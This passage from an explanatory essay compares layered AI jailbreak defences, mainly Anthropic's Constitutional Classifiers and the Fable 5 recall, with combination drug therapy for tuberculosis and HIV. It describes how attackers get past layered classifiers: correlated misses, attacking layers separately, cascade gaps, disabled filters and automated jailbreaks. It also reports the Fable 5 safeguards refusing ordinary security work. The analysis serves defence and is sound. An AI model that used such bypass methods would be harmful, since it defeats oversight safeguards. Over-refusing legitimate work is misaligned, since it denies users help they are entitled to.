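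The proof treats safeguards as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. For a forbidden prompt x and a large number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many of them.

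Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Then a program could go through all the prompts and proofs in order and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement. The program has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. If n is a million, log₂ n is only about 20. With a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

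The argument shows that any such checker will miss some truths about forbidden prompts, but it is much less clear that it shows some forbidden prompt must get through. The missed truths are about how short a program could produce the prompt. A safeguard has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, and the proof doesn't connect the two. A filter that blocks every request is also a simple counterexample to the broad claim, because it is a finite rule and no attack gets past it. The claim needs a further condition, presumably that the system must still answer harmless requests.

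Vassilev also covers real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter, but there are too many for anyone to compile it. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and a limit of a million tokens, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible prompts of the maximum length alone.

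The institute's record makes the conclusion plausible, even if the proof falls short of it. But the conclusion concerns whether a successful attack exists, and erosion is a change in how hard one is to find. The theorem applies whether experts need ten minutes or ten years to break a safeguard, and it applies as much on the day of release as a decade later. Similarly, bacteria could probably mutate to resist any antibiotic, but a doctor can't predict from that how soon resistance will appear.

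Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding prompts that beat a model's rules, and new rules make the search harder because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST's account, Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates and preparation for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

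The hours human experts need may become a poor guide to the cost of finding a jailbreak. In Franco's attacks, an open-weight model running on local machines wrote the prompts, so no human expert was needed to write them. If such attackers keep improving, the cost of finding a jailbreak could fall even while human experts need longer.

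## Combination therapy for tuberculosis and HIV

AI developers can't count on any one defence to hold. Doctors had a similar problem in the late 1940s, when the first effective antibiotic for tuberculosis began to fail within months. They responded by giving every patient two or more drugs at once. This combination therapy became the standard treatment for tuberculosis and later for HIV, but it works only under certain conditions.

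### Streptomycin alone

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and in the 1940s it was the most important cause of death among young adults in Europe and North America. Albert Schatz had discovered a new drug, streptomycin, in Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University. *Unravelling the 'Tangled Web'* (2015), a history of tuberculosis treatment in Britain, recounts that the British government bought only 50 kilograms of it in 1946. There wasn't enough for everyone, which made it easier to justify a trial in which some patients went without. The Medical Research Council, Britain's public body for medical research, set up such a trial.

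In *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, Crofton (2004) describes the trial, which he coordinated at a London hospital. The 107 patients were aged 15 to 30 and had advancing disease in both lungs. Cards in sealed envelopes, ordered by random numbers, assigned 55 patients to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone, then the standard treatment. The specialists who graded the chest X-rays didn't know who had received the drug.

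In the first six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. The gap narrowed in the next six months, when 8 of the 51 surviving streptomycin patients and 9 of the 37 surviving bed-rest patients died. Crofton saw patients improve on streptomycin and then often decline once their bacteria became resistant, especially after the fourth month. The Council had planned six months of daily treatment but stopped after four.

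Laboratory counts showed resistance building up inside patients. Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, cite Marjorie Pyle's finding that the share of resistant bacteria in a patient could rise from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 after five weeks of streptomycin, a 240-fold increase. If growth was exponential, the odds of resistance tripled every week, and resistant bacteria would have outnumbered sensitive ones after about ten weeks. D. A. Mitchison found that resistant bacteria could increase even while the total number of bacteria in a patient's sputum fell, so a patient could seem to be recovering when the treatment was already failing.

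### Adding more drugs

The Council's next trial added para-aminosalicylic acid, or PAS, a synthetic drug that also slowed tuberculosis. The Council published the results in *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950). According to Kerantzas and Jacobs, 70% of patients on streptomycin alone had streptomycin-resistant bacteria after 120 days, compared with at most 9% of those who took both drugs.

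The Council then tested different doses of PAS. Five grams a day was enough to treat the disease, but 41% of patients on that dose developed streptomycin resistance within five months, compared with 7% of those on 20 grams. If the Council had measured only whether patients got better, it might well have chosen the smaller dose.

But the larger dose was hard to take. *Practical Points in the Home Treatment of Tuberculosis*, a guide for doctors, warns that PAS can cause nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea, and reports that doctors often settled for 12 or 15 grams.

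A third drug, isoniazid, followed in the early 1950s. Used alone, it led to resistance in 70% of cases after three months, a rate similar to streptomycin's. Isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS together were the first treatment that doctors considered a cure, with relapse rates as low as 4% in groups treated for one to two years. Adding the third drug also protected the small number of patients whose bacteria were already resistant to one of the three when they arrived, because they still received two drugs that worked.

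Crofton's team in Edinburgh later reported curing all its patients with tuberculosis of the lungs, a disease that had until recently killed half the people who developed it. For several years other doctors didn't believe the figures.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a patient carries 10^9 bacteria, and one cell in 10^8 develops resistance to drug A and one in 10^7 to drug B. If the resistance mutations are independent, the chance that a given cell has both is 10^−8 × 10^−7 = 10^−15.

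| Type of resistance | Chance per cell | Expected cells among 10^9 |
|---|---|---|
| To drug A | 10^−8 | 10 |
| To drug B | 10^−7 | 100 |
| To both, through two separate mutations | 10^−15 | 0.000001 |
| To both, through one shared mutation | 10^−9 | 1 |

Either drug alone would almost certainly leave some resistant cells to multiply, but using both together would leave resistant cells in about one patient in a million, if resistance to both takes two separate mutations.

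The last row covers cross-resistance. A single mutation that defeats both drugs is ten times rarer here than resistance to drug A, but the patient still carries about one such cell on average and has a 63% chance (1 − e^−1) of carrying at least one. Adding the second drug lowers the expected number of resistant cells from ten to one, which is far too small a reduction.

The same two drugs work far less well when taken one after the other. If the patient takes only drug A, the ten resistant cells survive and, unless the immune system clears them, multiply back to 10^9. All of them now resist A, and new mutations will have made about 100 of them resistant to B as well. Switching to B then kills the others and leaves those 100 to multiply.

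Kerantzas and Jacobs do a similar calculation for real tuberculosis, using a rate of one resistant cell in 10^5 for each drug. A patient with severe disease may carry 10^10 bacteria. The expected number of cells resistant to two drugs is then one, and the expected number resistant to three is 0.00001. Two drugs could therefore fail in the worst cases even without cross-resistance.

Combination therapy suits tuberculosis unusually well because the bacteria become resistant almost entirely through their own mutations. In species that exchange plasmids, a bacterium can acquire several resistance genes at once, so the probabilities of resistance to each drug no longer multiply. This is one reason why success in a tuberculosis patient doesn't show that combining drugs would work across a whole hospital.

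### HIV

HIV is a virus, so antibiotics don't affect it, but it becomes resistant to antiviral drugs through the same process of mutation and selection. The first HIV drug, zidovudine, looked very effective in its main American trial. When researchers stopped the trial ahead of schedule in 1986, 19 of 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with 1 of 145 on zidovudine.

The benefit of zidovudine didn't last. By 1989 researchers had found resistant virus in patients who had taken the drug for six months or more. Concorde, a European trial, then compared immediate and delayed treatment in 1,749 infected people without symptoms. After three years, 92% of those who started immediately were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited. A single drug clearly wasn't enough, though resistance probably wasn't the only reason.

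Resistance arises more easily in HIV than in tuberculosis because the virus makes so many copying errors. Suppose it infects 100 million new cells a day and makes any particular error in three of every 100,000 copies, which is close to measured rates. If one error is enough to resist each drug, about 3,000 newly infected cells a day would carry resistance to a given drug. Resistance to two drugs would arise about once every 11 days, and resistance to three about once in a thousand years. This estimate leaves out fitness costs and the virus's ability to recombine, but it shows why two drugs might fail where three succeed.

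Trials in the 1990s supported this. One compared three treatments in 97 patients who had previously taken zidovudine: indinavir, from a new class of drugs; zidovudine with lamivudine, which attack the same viral enzyme; and all three drugs together. After 24 weeks, the virus was undetectable in 28 of 31 patients on all three drugs, 12 of 28 on indinavir alone and none of 30 on zidovudine with lamivudine. Earlier treatment had probably made zidovudine less effective, so many patients in the last group were getting little more than the effect of lamivudine.

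The researchers later offered all three drugs to everyone. At 100 weeks, the virus was undetectable in more than three quarters of the patients who had started all three together, compared with fewer than half of those who had added the missing drugs later. By then both groups were taking the same drugs, so the difference came from the order in which they had started them.

A larger American trial, ACTG 320, showed that triple therapy also kept people healthier. Its 1,156 patients took either two older drugs or the same kind of pair plus indinavir. During the trial, 11% of patients on two drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those on three.

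### How combinations fail

Using more drugs doesn't help much if one change defeats them all. Nevirapine and efavirenz, two HIV drugs, bind to the same part of a viral enzyme, and a single common mutation makes the virus resistant to both. A patient taking both would be close to the case in the last row of the table. The standard tuberculosis drugs work in different ways. Isoniazid, for example, stops the bacterium from building its cell wall, while rifampicin stops it from copying its genes into RNA.

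The drugs also have to reach the same bacteria or viruses at the same time. If only one of the drugs gets into a damaged part of the lung, the bacteria there are treated with that drug alone. Timing can cause the same problem. Nevirapine stays in the blood much longer than most of the drugs it is usually combined with, so a patient who stops them all on the same day may spend a week or more with only nevirapine in the body.

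Patients also have to keep taking all the drugs. Skipping one is in some ways more dangerous than skipping all of them, because the remaining drug then favours bacteria that resist it. A patient who accepted streptomycin injections but threw away the unpleasant PAS was then taking only streptomycin. The Tuberculosis Chemotherapy Centre in Madras noted in *A Concurrent Comparison of Intermittent (Twice-Weekly) Isoniazid plus Streptomycin and Daily Isoniazid* (1964) that patients at home often took their drugs irregularly, and tested a twice-weekly treatment that staff could supervise. Tuberculosis programmes later had staff watch patients take their medicine, and manufacturers put several drugs in one pill so patients could not skip just one.

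Earlier treatment with a single drug can make a later combination less effective. Velu, Dawson and colleagues (1964) treated patients who carried isoniazid-resistant bacteria after treatment with isoniazid alone had failed. They gave 46 patients streptomycin with pyrazinamide, another tuberculosis drug, and 36 patients streptomycin with PAS. Among the patients they could assess after a year, laboratory tests showed inactive disease in 71% of the pyrazinamide group and 50% of the PAS group. These patients could still benefit from combination therapy, but isoniazid, one of the best drugs to include, no longer worked for them.

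### Resistance to the combinations themselves

Combination therapy hasn't prevented multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, which resists both isoniazid and rifampicin, the two most important drugs in the standard treatment. Crofton's group traced treatment failures to resistance caused by poor prescribing or by patients not taking their drugs. Today many people also catch a strain that is already resistant, so a patient can have multidrug-resistant disease without missing a dose.

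The latest World Health Organization (WHO) estimates show that 370,000 of the 10.6 million people who developed tuberculosis in 2025 had a rifampicin-resistant form (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). Only 42% of those 370,000 started treatment for it. Treatment succeeds in about 70% of patients with resistant disease, compared with 90% of those whose bacteria are still sensitive to the standard drugs.

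An estimated 3.2% of people with a first episode of tuberculosis in 2024 had resistant disease, compared with 16% of people who had had tuberculosis before, according to WHO figures reported in ContagionLive's *WHO Reports Declines in TB Incidence and Drug-Resistant TB* (2025). Treatment may have selected resistant bacteria in the second group, but people who started with resistant bacteria were also less likely to be cured, and so more likely to need treatment again, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the difference.

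The same estimates suggest resistance can fall even while doctors keep using the drugs. In 2015 the shares were 4.7% and 19%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the fall is unclear, but the estimates show no steady rise of the kind a simple selection model would predict. However, some patients are running out of alternatives. WHO estimated in *Drug-resistant TB* that 18% of multidrug- or rifampicin-resistant cases in 2022 were also resistant to a fluoroquinolone, a type of antibiotic that doctors use when standard drugs fail.

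The leading HIV drug is now dolutegravir, which most patients take with two others. HIV develops resistance to it unusually rarely, but trials of dolutegravir alone still produced resistance in some patients. In March 2024 WHO reported that treatments containing dolutegravir controlled the virus in more than 90% of people. Among patients whose virus was not under control, surveys found dolutegravir resistance in 3.9% to 8.6%, and in 19.6% of one group that had switched from older treatment while their virus levels were high. Many people in that group may already have had virus resistant to the partner drugs, so dolutegravir would have been acting largely alone.

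### Questions for layered AI defences

In AI, combination means making every request pass several defences, or layering. The medical conditions translate into questions that a developer could test:

- Does one jailbreak defeat several layers? Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same disguise, so multiplying their false negative rates would make the system look much safer than it is.
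- Does every harmful request have to pass every layer? An older version of the product, or a type of file that one classifier can't read, could leave a route with only one working defence.
- Does the developer keep every layer switched on and strict enough? Users may complain about a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, much as patients complained about PAS, and a weaker setting may look adequate until attackers adapt.
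- Can attackers practise on one layer at a time? If each of two independent layers lets through one attempt in a thousand, beating both by chance takes about a million attempts. An attacker who can work on each layer separately, and then combine the two solutions, might need only about two thousand.

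## Layered classifiers at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published attack results for several versions of its safety classifiers, with either one or two layers. The results provide a partial test of these questions.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic named its Constitutional Classifiers after the constitution each one starts from, a written list of what the classifier should allow and block. In the January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues, the list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed topics, a classifier tends to block anything that mentions chemistry.

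The team gives the list to a language model without refusal training, which writes requests and answers on both kinds of topic. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, adds harmless requests from contractors, and trains the classifiers on the result. The developer doesn't have to wait for attackers to supply examples, and can change what a classifier blocks by editing the list, generating new data and retraining. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were then diverted to a weaker model.

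The first design had an input classifier and an output classifier. While the model wrote its answer, the output classifier kept estimating how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate got too high, the answer stopped partway through. The model's own refusal training was a further layer.

Sharma's team measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts written by paid attackers. About 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards. The figure was probably this low because many attackers had toned down their questions to get them past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced it only slightly, to 14%, while the input classifier reduced it to 2% and the output classifier to 0.5%.

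### The first tests

The team recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. About 183 people actively tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000. The team's central estimate is that they spent about 4,700 hours, though it may have been as few as 3,200. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

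But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. The team then built a less strict version that needed less computing and focused on chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It used 23.7% more computing than the model alone and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Sharma and colleagues noted in their announcement that this increase wasn't statistically significant.

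In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

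Anthropic made the challenge easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix any weaknesses it found.

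The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the earlier bounty counted only a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, because one that worked on fewer would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection seems right for an attacker who knows most of a process and is missing one step. Nine of the 113 bounty reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard.

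### Three redesigns

In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei now the lead authors. The paper compares the first design with three later ones by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries from attackers. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

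In the first design, neither classifier judged the answer alongside the question, so an answer that looked harmless by itself could get through even if the question would have made its meaning obvious. The team's first redesign replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It used 50% more compute than the original pair.

The second redesign was a two-stage cascade, meant to reduce the computing required. A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block. The small classifier uses about a third as much computing as the large one, so the average exchange takes 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 43% of the computing needed to run the large one on everything. With newer models and other engineering improvements, the cascade used less than a fifth as much computing as the exchange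 classifier.

The third redesign replaced the small classifier with a probe. A language model computes many numbers, called activations, for each word it reads or writes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

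| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Hours to find | Computing (first design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 27 on average for the four universal jailbreaks | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 100 for the one universal jailbreak | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 33 on average | 27.8 | 0.036% |
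| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 30 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The hours are harder to compare than the rates because attackers reported their own hours, and some figures cover only universal jailbreaks while others cover every high-risk vulnerability. The quickest vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, the longest such time among the four designs, so the exchange classifier's other vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours.

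Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% extra computing when it guards Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version on a different model. Protection came to need much less computing over that year, which is the opposite of erosion in the third sense.

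The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when the team rebuilt the first design for the 2026 comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than either of the two designs before it. To get the 0.05% figure, Anthropic had the system score a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a trial alongside the live service. That figure includes any harmful requests the system flagged correctly, so the rate of mistaken refusals would be somewhat lower.

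### How strong the evidence is

The vulnerability rate fell by almost three quarters from the first design to the last, but that estimate is based on very few findings. If attackers find vulnerabilities at random, at a constant rate per query, the 95% confidence interval is 0.010 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the first design and 0.001 to 0.032 for the exchange classifier. If these two designs were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of their 15 combined findings about a quarter of the time.

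The three later designs combined provide somewhat better evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about one time in 22. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because one skilled attacker may send thousands of related queries.

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, and gave attackers practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped attackers. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that answered only some questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. And it stopped charging queries against a limited credit, so people may have sent more queries for each vulnerability they found. That would lower the rate even if the classifiers were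 no better.

The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Sharma and colleagues argue that the change of model mattered little between the first two designs, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. This argument is weaker for the final design, whose probe reads the activations of the model it guards.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but this is also weak evidence. At the first design's rate of four in 695,000 queries, testers would find none in 198,000 queries about a third of the time.

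How well the two-stage cascade holds up depends heavily on who is attacking it. Sharma and colleagues call the cascade production-grade in an abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper. They report there that no attack in more than 560,000 queries got detailed answers to all eight questions. In a footnote to the full paper, however, they report that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

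Automated attacks soon became a bigger problem. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic has since automated its own red-teaming. An October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares that system with the best human bounty submissions on eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

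These results suggest that the human bounties underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. They don't prove that the classifiers got weaker, because a better answer to one question isn't a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's own automated system may have advantages that outsiders lack.

### When do two layers count as two?

Like two tuberculosis drugs, two classifiers help most when whatever beats one doesn't usually beat the other.

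Suppose each of two classifiers misses a share m of attacks, and either can block a request. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each classifier misses 5% of attacks (m = 5%) and their misses are uncorrelated, 0.25% of attacks get past both. With ρ = 0.1, that share rises to 0.73%, nearly three times as much, and with ρ = 0.5 it rises to 2.6%. If the classifiers miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1 and 5% get past both, so the second classifier adds nothing.

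The gap between independent and correlated failure grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they're perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai discuss AI safety techniques in general, not classifiers, and tentatively conclude that many of these techniques could fail for the same reasons. They suggest that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances over one that fails less often.

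The probe seems to be a good example. Sharma's team compared how the probe and the outside classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores correlated less with the small outside classifier's than two outside classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an outside classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining two outside classifiers did. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe uses the model's activations, while an outside classifier uses the text.

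This measurement covers only errors on attacks people had already made, and an adaptive attacker will look for requests that both layers miss. A low correlation on old attacks shows that such requests are less common, but they may not be hard to find. There may also be cross-resistance between the probe and refusal training, because both depend on the same model. An attack that made the model internally represent a harmful request as harmless might defeat both. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the final answer.

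The 2025 results don't show whether the original two classifiers made independent errors. The input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that beat refusal training (2% out of 14%), and the output classifier let through one in four of those (0.5% out of 2%). The errors were independent if the output classifier alone would also let through one in four of the attacks that beat refusal training. A lower rate would mean the two classifiers shared some weaknesses.

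Replacing these two classifiers with a single exchange classifier apparently made the system stronger, although the difference could be due to chance. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a system has, just as two drugs that both fail to reach the same part of the lung may do less good than one drug that reaches it.

Most requests meet only the first classifier in the two-stage cascade, so it isn't really combination therapy either. A request can get through by beating either stage. If each stage misses 5% of attacks independently, the cascade misses 5% at the first stage and 5% of the remaining 95% at the second, or 9.75% in total, almost twice as many as one classifier alone. The team reduced this problem by making the first stage flag the vast majority of known attacks, along with many harmless requests that the second stage has to sort out. Such a cascade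 can come close to the protection of its second stage with much less compute, but it doesn't multiply the protection of the two stages.

The final design has the same limit, because an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the outside classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to that classifier, so the only safeguards on the other 94.5% are the probe and the model's refusal training.

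Attackers can also study the layers separately. *STACK* (2025) reports an attack that defeated each layer in turn and succeeded on 71% of harmful requests against a system built from open-weight safeguards.

Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on traffic from its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic also lost the layer that might have revealed the problem.

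Anthropic later had a model search the affected chats for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. The damage may therefore have been small, but an attacker with access to that route wouldn't have needed to beat the classifiers. Multiplying the classifiers' miss rates would have given a completely wrong estimate of how well those 133 million exchanges were protected.

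### What a jailbreak costs in answer quality

A jailbreak that gets past every layer may still be of little use if it makes the model's answers worse. This loss of quality is part of the jailbreak's fitness cost. Sharma's team measured it for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using science questions from GPQA. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, 49% with one attack, and 32.3% with the other, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

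These losses matter more in a task with many steps. As a rough illustration, if an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and the model gets each right at its GPQA rate, the chance of all ten being correct is about 5% without an attack, 0.08% with the milder attack, and 0.001% with the harsher one.

But the two attacks differ greatly in how much they reduce the model's usefulness, and Sharma and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests attackers could develop others that reduce it less. An attacker can also try several jailbreaks and keep the one that gives the best answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which gave this loss its name, found that some jailbreaks made a model up to 91% less useful while others did not reduce its usefulness at all. Resistance mutations also vary in how much they weaken bacteria, and those that weaken them least have the best chance of spreading.

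Jailbreaks also seem to reduce a model's performance less as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when given the most time to think. This appears to be partly because stronger models can follow complicated instructions that confuse weaker ones.

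*The Jailbreak Tax* found no such benefit when it compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The newer study is probably the better guide to current systems, because it covers more capable models and mostly uses jailbreaks that experienced attackers developed against real safeguards.

Most jailbreaks in the newer study rarely got past the classifiers, and those that did usually made the answers worse. Some got through 52% to 92% of the time but lowered the model's score by about a third. The automated attack from the UK institute largely avoided this trade-off. It got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Making the attack better at beating the classifier didn't make the answers worse. A 2% loss at each of ten steps would cut the chance of success by less than a fifth.

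Zhu and colleagues may somewhat understate how much jailbreaks worsen a model's answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the one with the highest score, but an attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't choose so well. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than many practical tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, some of the same jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making answers worse when arguing that a model is safe to release.

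## The recall and repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported way around Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic retrained a classifier, and the model returned less than three weeks later. The repair made the model less useful to people doing legitimate work, so the episode is relevant to the third sense of erosion, in which the same protection requires greater sacrifices.

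### Testing before release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with extra safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. This switch is called a fallback.

In the month before release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also hired outside testers and ran bug bounties. These were the main results, as reported in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*:

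| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on specific, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | No working ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days | One working attack on a Firefox flaw, against an earlier version of the safeguards |
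| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Jailbreaks for single questions and some multi-step actions, but no complete long attack |

10a Labs and Trajectory Labs tested the safeguards on Opus 4.8, not on Fable 5. In an internal test, an automated attacker that could go back and retry after each refusal succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards. Most of the tasks in that test were much simpler than a real cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build browser exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), but only after 27 turns on average.

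The UK institute's result matters most because it tested the version that Anthropic released. In a few hours of testing, it got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. A partial way past the safeguards therefore existed on the day of release, so the bypass reported three days later isn't by itself evidence of erosion. The institute warned that its test was short and its methods still new, so the result doesn't show how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

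### The safety margin

Attackers and defenders make many of the same requests in cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories, two of which it calls dual use because the same help can serve attack or defence:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though they block some by mistake |
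| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the first two categories that the classifiers block anyway. It makes jailbreaking harder because an attacker has to disguise a harmful request more thoroughly. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. If a harmful request scores 0.9, a jailbreak has to lower its score by at least 0.4. If Anthropic moves the cut-off to 0.2, the jailbreak has to lower it by at least 0.7, but the classifier now also blocks every harmless request that scores between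 0.2 and 0.5.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions, on average, involved a fallback, but the fallbacks were concentrated in certain kinds of work. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it had anything to do with cybersecurity. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests, the fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

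A wide margin probably also leads to more jailbreak reports, because testers can get through harmless requests that the classifiers would normally block and report each one as a bypass.

### The order of 12 June

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

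The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The security firm 0DIN (2026) instead attributes the recall to a jailbreak that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a few days earlier. The security expert Bruce Schneier also noted that month, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), that people had got round the restriction within days. The public jailbreak may have added to the pressure, but the Amazon report is the better-supported cause. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing that report with the government, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* also gives it as the reason.

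### How serious was the bypass?

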